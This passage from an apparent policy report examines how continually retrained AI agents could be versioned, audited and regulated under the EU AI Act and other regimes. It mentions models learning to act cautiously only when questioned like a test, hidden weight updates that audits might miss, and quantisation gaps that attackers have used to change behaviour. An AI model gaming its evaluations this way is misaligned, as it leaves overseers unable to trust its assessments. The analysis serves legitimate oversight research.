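Liu and colleagues say explicitly that the reviews do not apply to the updated model. Over one sequence of six updates, the model's score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell by 13.7 points, and most of that loss came with the first update. They also used the size of a model's cells to predict how far its behaviour would move, but the prediction was too low by a factor of between 16 and 383. They measured forgetting with general benchmarks and the model's ability to predict text, so it's unclear how the updates would affect refusals.

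The hash must cover the extra file as well as the released one, because an operator who hashed only the released file would miss every update. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers used the same gaps to make a full-precision model behave differently from its compressed form. They argue that an audit would notice a hidden update, because teaching a model a whole set of facts shifts its benchmark scores. However, an audit might miss an update that taught one harmful response to one phrase.

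An ordinary adapter, kept in its own file, also leaves the released weights unchanged and is just as easy to remove. The new method differs by limiting how far each weight can move. In all 16 successful runs that allowed the comparison, forcing an adapter's changes into the cells reduced the damage to the model's other knowledge. However, limiting each weight does not set a limit on how much the model's behaviour can change.

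The room for new learning also runs out. When each update starts from where the last one finished, the weights drift towards the edges of their cells. The developer must eventually round them again, which creates a new released file. Liu and colleagues call this file a major version and the smaller updates minor versions. In the experiments, rounding the weights again changed between 1.1% and 34.6% of the codes. Even with a new file after every second update, the share of new facts that one model learned fell from 76% to 38% over six updates. Nearly all the experiments with repeated updates are single runs, and they teach facts, not skills or habits.

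### Releasing only the versions that pass

*SoftModel* (Xie, 2026) lets the weights change freely, but only in a working copy. Customers use a committed version, which the system replaces only if the working copy scores higher on recent examples it hasn't trained on. The system discards updates that make the working copy worse, and an operator can restore any earlier committed version.

Each SoftModel version also has its own store of training examples, and the system trains every candidate from scratch on that store. This avoids most of the problems with logs and deletion. A developer can rebuild a version from its examples, or remove a customer's examples and train a replacement without them. The developer would still have to deal with earlier versions and their stores separately.

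Retraining from scratch is practical in these experiments because the models are tiny. Their weights take up kilobytes, so a two-terabyte model is millions of times larger. Retraining a model of that size every five hours, on everything it has ever learned, is not feasible. The experiments therefore demonstrate the procedure but aren't evidence that it would work for a large agent.

SoftModel's gate is also fairly weak. It requires a higher score but not a statistically significant improvement, so a candidate that is no better than the current version could pass by luck almost half the time. The stricter gate in *The Frontier Must Grow* requires a significant improvement, allows a drop of no more than 5 points on the tests from any earlier release, and counts a missing measurement as a failure. Keeping the test data separate from the training data also takes care. In an early set of Xie's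 experiments, the system briefly trained its candidates on the same examples it used to judge them. Xie separated the two and repeated the runs, and the conclusions held.

*LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes "governed continual release" for large models. Every update would have to leave reviewable evidence, pass tests with understandable criteria, and be possible to roll back. The evidence would include what changed in the data and objectives, which abilities got worse, and who approved the release.

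The proposal is sensible but untested. Jiang and colleagues examined public evidence about more than 20 models to see which of their principles developers follow, but left this one out. Good records also don't enforce anything by themselves. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* describes a tool that checks an agent's records and compares versions but relies on someone else to block a bad release.

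The pace of updates may be the hardest part. If a model were updated every five hours and a person needed two hours to review each update, reviewing would take nearly ten hours a day. Automatic tests would have to approve most updates, with people handling the exceptions. A cautious developer would also release each checkpoint to a few customers first. If that stage lasted a day, about five checkpoints would be live under one product name.

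### When hosted models change or disappear

A customer who rents a model can't keep a checkpoint. Michaelov and colleagues describe how this undermines research. When they wrote, GPT-4o had three dated versions, and the default version could change. Results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a test of recognising prime numbers differed by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions of each model. Nobody can now repeat the test on those versions of GPT-3.5, because OpenAI has withdrawn them.

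Michaelov and colleagues say that a provider could largely solve the problem by letting customers choose an exact version, keeping old versions available for a reasonable period and giving some assurance that it has done both. They knew of no provider that did all three. Where these measures are missing, they advise researchers to report the model's approximate version and the date of each experiment. These details at least show readers when they shouldn't expect the same behaviour.

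The shop would have the same problem if its provider withdrew the January model, because it could no longer run that model on the June notes to complete its crossed test.

The surest protection is to use a model with downloadable weights and keep a copy, along with the software that runs it. If a team can't afford this, the next best option is to test the old model with the current memory as soon as the provider announces that model's retirement.

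## When a changed model must be assessed again

A safety assessment describes the version of an agent that someone tested. If the agent keeps learning, its customers use later versions, and the assessment becomes less reliable with each update. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives the example of a coding assistant that learns from whatever satisfies its users. When it refuses a request, some users reply, usually truthfully, that they are security professionals who need the answer for a test. After thousands of these exchanges, the assistant refuses less often even though nobody has attacked it, and an earlier report on its refusals would now be wrong.

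Rules for continually trained agents have to specify which changes require a new assessment, who keeps the records, who may inspect them and who is responsible for any harm. Most existing rules were written for finished products, but the EU's AI Act has provisions for systems that keep learning.

### How the EU AI Act treats learning systems

The Act places its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems. These include AI for hiring, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, as well as AI that protects people's safety in certain regulated products. An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk, but the shop's refund agent probably isn't. Before a company puts a high-risk system on the market, it must, as the system's "provider", complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets requirements on matters such as accuracy, data and human oversight.

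Article 3(23) defines a "substantial modification" as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter its intended purpose. As CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains, the modified system then counts as a new one and needs a new conformity assessment. (CERRE is a Brussels think tank, and several of its corporate members, including Apple and Microsoft, supported or contributed to the project.)

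Article 43(4) makes an exception for high-risk systems that continue to learn. Their changes do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. Recital 128, in the European Commission's online edition, describes this learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". That phrase is not limited to weights, so it could also cover an agent that learns only through its memory. Article 15, on accuracy and robustness, also requires providers of learning systems to reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later learning.

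A provider can therefore retrain a high-risk agent every day without repeating the assessment every day. How much the agent can change before it needs a new assessment depends on the original documentation. CERRE points out that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the first assessment, though later changes must stay within the limits of the risk assessment. The exception probably shouldn't protect a provider that wrote only "the weights will change daily", because that describes the method but not the resulting changes in performance.

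When a new assessment is due, EU product guidance lets companies skip tests on anything the change didn't affect. This helps much less after retraining a model than after replacing one component of a machine, because training on one subject can change a model's behaviour on others. The provider would have to run the tests to find out what had stayed the same.

As of June 2026, the European Commission had not yet published its guidelines on substantial modification. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover only whether a system is high-risk. They aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

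The high-risk rules do not apply yet. In July, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A system on the market by the relevant date stays outside the rules until its design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. If regulators decide that retraining alone doesn't change a system's design, a hiring agent released in November 2027 could retrain every night for years without a conformity assessment.

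### Later changes to general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which other companies build into their own products. A company that modifies someone else's model can become the provider of the modified model, with a provider's duties, if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The rough threshold in the Commission's guidelines is a modification that uses one-third as much computing power as training the original model did.

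Frequent small updates would rarely reach the threshold of a third of the original computing power. If a company retrained a general-purpose model each night with 0.01% of that power, the updates would take about nine years to get there, even if regulators added them together. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) cites a broader objection from the researchers Hacker and Holweg. They argue that some techniques, such as editing particular facts in the weights or adjusting a model's activations as it runs, use almost no computing power but can substantially alter its behaviour.

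US state laws face a similar difficulty. California's SB 53 applies to models whose training used more than a set amount of computing power, and New York's RAISE Act also focuses on the developers of the most advanced models. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, argues that training compute becomes a less reliable guide to what a model can do if the model gains abilities in use. A column in Mint, an Indian newspaper, describes an example from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A model with one billion parameters at first solved none of the puzzles in a test set, but solved more than 70% after it wrote its own training notes and updated its weights on them. Results on one set of puzzles are weak evidence of dangerous abilities, but the model improved greatly while remaining far too small to attract a regulator's attention.

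### Change plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the maker of a medical device specify, in a predetermined change control plan, how its AI model will change after approval. The FDA can then assess those changes in advance, along with the device. This is the closest precedent for approving an agent that retrains, and the EU's exception for learning systems follows much the same idea.

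The plans work only if they are specific, because a vague plan allows the developer to change the model without anyone else being able to check the changes. Afdideh and colleagues report that audits of past and current FDA submissions found that companies persistently left out technical details needed to judge how reliable a model was and how it had changed.

Even a good change plan for one AI system can miss how changes to that system affect others. CERRE describes a hypothetical hospital where one AI system estimates each patient's risk before surgery. A second system uses the estimate to suggest doses of anaesthetic, and a third uses it to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The maker of the risk system then retrains it on newer patients, as its change plan allows, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. But the other two systems were set up for the old scores,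 so the ward system, which nobody has changed, might now miss patients who are getting worse.

A general agent is harder to plan for than any of these. A system that estimates surgical risk does one task, and the hospital eventually learns whether each estimate was right. A general agent might write code and answer medical questions, so its developer can't list every acceptable change. The list would also need to include behaviours that must stay the same, including ones that developers may not think to test, such as GPT-4o's agreeableness.

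Change plans suit narrow uses best. A developer could write one for an agent's work on refunds or job applications, and stop the agent from doing anything outside that work. The agent would be somewhat less useful than a general one, but an assessor would have something definite to check.

### A hiring agent that retrains every night

Suppose a provider sells the shop an agent that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. The provider completes the agent's conformity assessment in January 2028, after the EU rules for hiring systems take effect. Each night the provider retrains the agent's weights on recruiters' decisions, and the agent keeps notes on what each manager prefers.

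The technical documentation describes the retraining and sets a limit on bias. Among equally qualified applicants, the share of men on the shortlist may exceed the share of women by no more than 3 percentage points. The gap starts at 1 point and widens by 0.02 points a night. No single update looks important, but the gap reaches the limit after 100 nights.

| Change | Likely result under the AI Act | Main uncertainty |
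|---|---|---|
| Nightly retraining within the limit | No new assessment | How precisely the provider must describe the changes in advance |
| The gap passes 3 points | A new assessment | Which update counts as the change |
| Notes on managers' preferences build up | No new assessment if the documentation covers them and the limit holds | Whether a growing memory counts as learning |
| The provider switches to a new base model | A new assessment, unless the documentation covers it | How large an effect on compliance matters |
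| The shop starts using the agent for promotions | A new assessment, with the shop taking on a provider's duties | How far a purpose can widen before it becomes a new one |

These results follow from the wording of the Act and CERRE's reading of it, and no court has tested them. The gradual increase in bias is the most awkward case because the definition refers to "a change", whereas here a hundred tiny changes together exceed the limit. CERRE suggests that regulators could periodically check whether a series of minor updates has added up to a substantial modification. The check could compare each version with the one that passed in January, because comparing it with the previous night's version would miss the accumulated change.

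Testing the weights and the memory separately can miss a change that appears when they are combined. A provider might find a gap of 2 points when it tests the new weights with an empty memory, and another gap of 2 points when it gives the new notes to the January model. With the new weights and notes together, the gap could still be 5 points. The Act's definition concerns the whole AI system, so assessing either part alone shouldn't be enough. But the definition doesn't require testing every combination of weights and memory, and a provider could easily run the two simpler tests and believe it had complied.

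If the provider tries each night's version on a few customers first, it isn't clear whether this counts as research or deployment. The Act exempts research and testing before release, but not tests in real-world conditions. High-risk systems have separate rules for such tests, which require a testing plan, registration and the informed consent of the people involved. Following these rules for every nightly version would probably be unworkable, which makes it important whether the original documentation covers the update.

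The refund agent raises a different problem because it never had a conformity assessment. If the shop's personnel staff began asking it to compare applicants' CVs, its use could gradually become high-risk without anyone deciding to change its purpose. CERRE notes that the Act is unclear about this case, and about an agent that takes on such work by itself as part of a broader task.

### Who keeps the records and who can inspect them

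The provider of a high-risk system must keep technical documentation, including a plan for monitoring the system after release. The Commission has to publish guidance and a template for these plans by 2 September 2027, three months before the hiring rules apply.

For most uses the Act lists, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. Outside bodies currently assess only biometric systems in that group. The provider of the hiring agent would therefore decide whether its own update was substantial and, if so, whether the new version passed. This avoids long waits for an inspector but makes later inspection more important.

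Regulation 2026/1744 lets the European Commission's AI Office inspect some AI systems. The office can enter a company's premises, copy its records and appoint outside auditors. It can also order the company to provide access to a system, explain how it works, and retain data and documents. With some exceptions, these powers cover systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and systems built into very large online platforms. If the hiring agent's provider used another company's model, a national authority would normally supervise the agent instead.

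An order to retain "data and documents" could plausibly cover saved checkpoints, but the regulation doesn't mention them. Such an order also can't recover weights or notes that the provider deleted before anyone knew they would matter.

Records can also get lost between companies. CERRE finds that the Act doesn't directly require a company that modifies another company's system to tell the original provider. If the modifier becomes the new provider, the original one must normally share information and give reasonable technical access, but the Act doesn't specify how much. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one.

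### Proposals for agents that keep changing

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests four measures: limits on how far an agent may drift from its assessed state, logs of what it learns, a separation between stable and learning components, and continuous certification. It says none of them is fully developed.

#### Limits on drift

A drift limit would require a new assessment when the agent's behaviour moved too far from the version that passed. It would also give each assessment an expected lifetime. If the agent starts a distance m from the limit and moves at most δ per update, the assessment should hold for at least

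N = m / δ

updates. For the hiring agent, this is 2 / 0.02 = 100 nights.

The provider would have to act sooner because its measurements are uncertain. Suppose it tests the agent on 20,000 equally qualified applications from men and 20,000 from women, and the agent shortlists about half. The measured gap then has a standard error of 0.5 points. To be 95% confident that the true gap is below 3 points, the provider needs a measured gap below about 2.2. The agent would typically reach that limit after 60 nights.

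Nobody can know δ in advance, because an agent that has drifted slowly for months can change abruptly after one unusual batch of data. A drift limit also covers only the behaviours that someone measures. A limit on the distance between the old and new weights would cover every behaviour, but a very small change in the weights can have a large effect on behaviour. The best option is probably to set a fixed limit for each of the most important behaviours and occasionally run broader tests for unexpected changes.

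#### Logs of what the agent learned

If the hiring agent starts to favour men, a log could show which recruiters' decisions the agent had learned from that week. Without a log, investigators would have little chance of finding the source of the bias.

But a useful log holds people's applications, corrections and complaints, possibly for years. An applicant may ask the provider to delete her data while an inspector wants the provider to keep it. Storing only summaries would protect privacy better but make it harder to repeat the training. A reader also can't tell from a log why the training had a particular effect, and in a case of subliminal learning may find nothing suspicious in it.

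#### Separate stable and learning components

Developers could try to keep an agent's safety behaviour in one component and let only another component learn. The main obstacle is that today's models use the same weights to produce refusals and useful answers. In the Oxford group's terms, nothing separates "safety weights" from "capability weights".

Freezing the main model and training an adapter keeps the new weights in a separate file, but the adapter still contributes to every answer, including those the main model would have refused to give. Removing the adapter helps after a failure but doesn't prevent one.

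#### Continuous certification

Under continuous certification, regulators would monitor an agent throughout its use instead of approving it once. This suits agents that keep changing, since each new version would bring new evidence. It also gives developers an incentive to improve an agent's test results without making it safer.

If evaluation sessions enter the training data, the agent may learn to behave cautiously when a conversation looks like a test. Evaluators can keep their sessions out of the data and change the questions often, but the agent may still learn from ordinary use to recognise formal, systematic questioning. Monitoring real conversations makes it harder for the agent to game the assessment. However, it also lets regulators see private exchanges, and Wilf-Townsend warns that continuous, individual monitoring could raise serious privacy concerns.

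The cost would fall hardest on small developers, because the number of trials needed doesn't depend on how many customers a company has. Running 765 trials on each nightly version, enough to have a good chance of noticing a fall in refusals from 99% to 97%, adds up to about 280,000 trials a year for one behaviour. Ten behaviours would take 2.8 million trials, which would cost about $140,000 a year at an assumed price of 5 cents each, before allowing for the false alarms that come with frequent testing.

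European lawmakers have made some allowances for small firms, such as a simpler quality management system. These reduce paperwork but not the number of trials needed to detect a change. A small developer could save more by retraining weekly instead of daily, which would cut the number of tests by a factor of seven. Regulators could encourage this by basing the required testing on how often the weights change and how much harm the agent could do.

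### Rules for the whole system

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose putting less weight on the model itself and adding rules for systems, companies, agents and cloud services. They argue that tests before release miss abilities a model gains later from tools, extra computing time or special data. They expect continual learning to make this problem worse, since a safe model could become unsafe through malicious training data or by accidentally unlearning its safety training.

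For an agent with changing weights, the most useful of these may be fixed limits on what it can do. Suppose the shop's payment system rejects any refund that lacks the manager's approval code. Even if nightly retraining made the refund agent far too generous, it couldn't pay an unapproved refund. The shop would need to test this control again only when the payment system changed or the agent gained another way to move money. No similar control exists for the hiring agent, because its ranking is a judgement that no simple rule can check.

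Rules for companies would cover how a developer makes decisions, such as who approves an update and whether staff can report concerns. This avoids assessing every version. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that this approach can turn into box-ticking, that it works poorly for open models that anyone can modify, and that licences can favour established companies. Wilf-Townsend adds that inspecting a developer's conduct before release is less useful if the important changes happen once customers have the model.

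Cloud companies could also watch for suspicious activity by customers who run models on their computers. Goemans and colleagues see major legal, commercial and technical hurdles, including privacy, and mainly suggest investigating the idea.

A sceptic could say that the underlying model still determines most of what an agent can do, and that many separate new rules would leave regulators with too much to oversee. Goemans and colleagues accept that models must still be tested, and want the new rules to complement that testing. Nine of the 11 authors, including the first two, work at Google DeepMind, which would benefit if responsibility moved towards the companies that use its models. The payment example suggests that their argument is partly right, but Google DeepMind's interest is a reason to look closely at who would bear the new duties.

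### Who answers for harm

Wilf-Townsend describes a case in which three parties might share the blame. A developer takes effective steps to stop its model from discriminating by race. A software company then retrains the model for the insurance industry, and an insurance agent uses the retrained model every day. The model learns from this use and begins to discriminate illegally, though the insurance agent never intended it.

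The insurance agent's actions caused the change, but he may know nothing about training models. The developer knows far more but no longer controls what the model learns. The software company is between them, and it chose to adapt a general tool to an industry with particular risks. Today the developer is the natural target for regulation because it usually has both the expertise and the control, but continual learning could separate expertise from control.

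The Mint columnist, a partner at the law firm Trilegal, would place most of the liability on whoever deploys the model. He compares AI to electricity, where the power company's responsibility ends at the household's meter. Developers would first have to build safeguards that survive continual learning. Businesses using the model would then be strictly liable, meaning they would have to pay for any harm regardless of the precautions they took. He wants the liability to be serious enough that nobody would use such a model carelessly.

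This seems reasonable when a business controls the training. If a law firm runs its own copy of a model and decides which documents it learns from, the firm is well placed to limit what goes wrong. It is much less reasonable for the shop, whose provider trains one set of weights on sessions from all its customers. A bad update could come from other customers' data and reach the shop overnight. In the electricity comparison, that fault is on the power company's side of the meter. Making the shop pay would encourage caution, but the shop can't inspect the weights and may not know when they changed.

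Liability should therefore depend largely on who controls the updates. Someone who deliberately trains a model to break the law should also be liable for the result, though Wilf-Townsend notes that such people may be hard to find or unable to pay. It is still unclear how much a developer should owe for selling a model that users could modify so easily. Under the AI Act, a company that modifies a system can take on a provider's duties, but this rule concerns compliance and doesn't by itself determine who compensates a victim.

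Courts would also need evidence of what caused the harm. If the refund agent makes unauthorised payments, the shop may blame the provider's retraining, while the provider blames the notes in the shop's memory. A crossed test could help, but the provider probably holds the old checkpoints and the shop may hold the old notes, so each could withhold evidence the other needs. Even with all four results, courts would need a rule for dividing the blame, because some of the payments may have happened only because the new weights were combined with the new notes.
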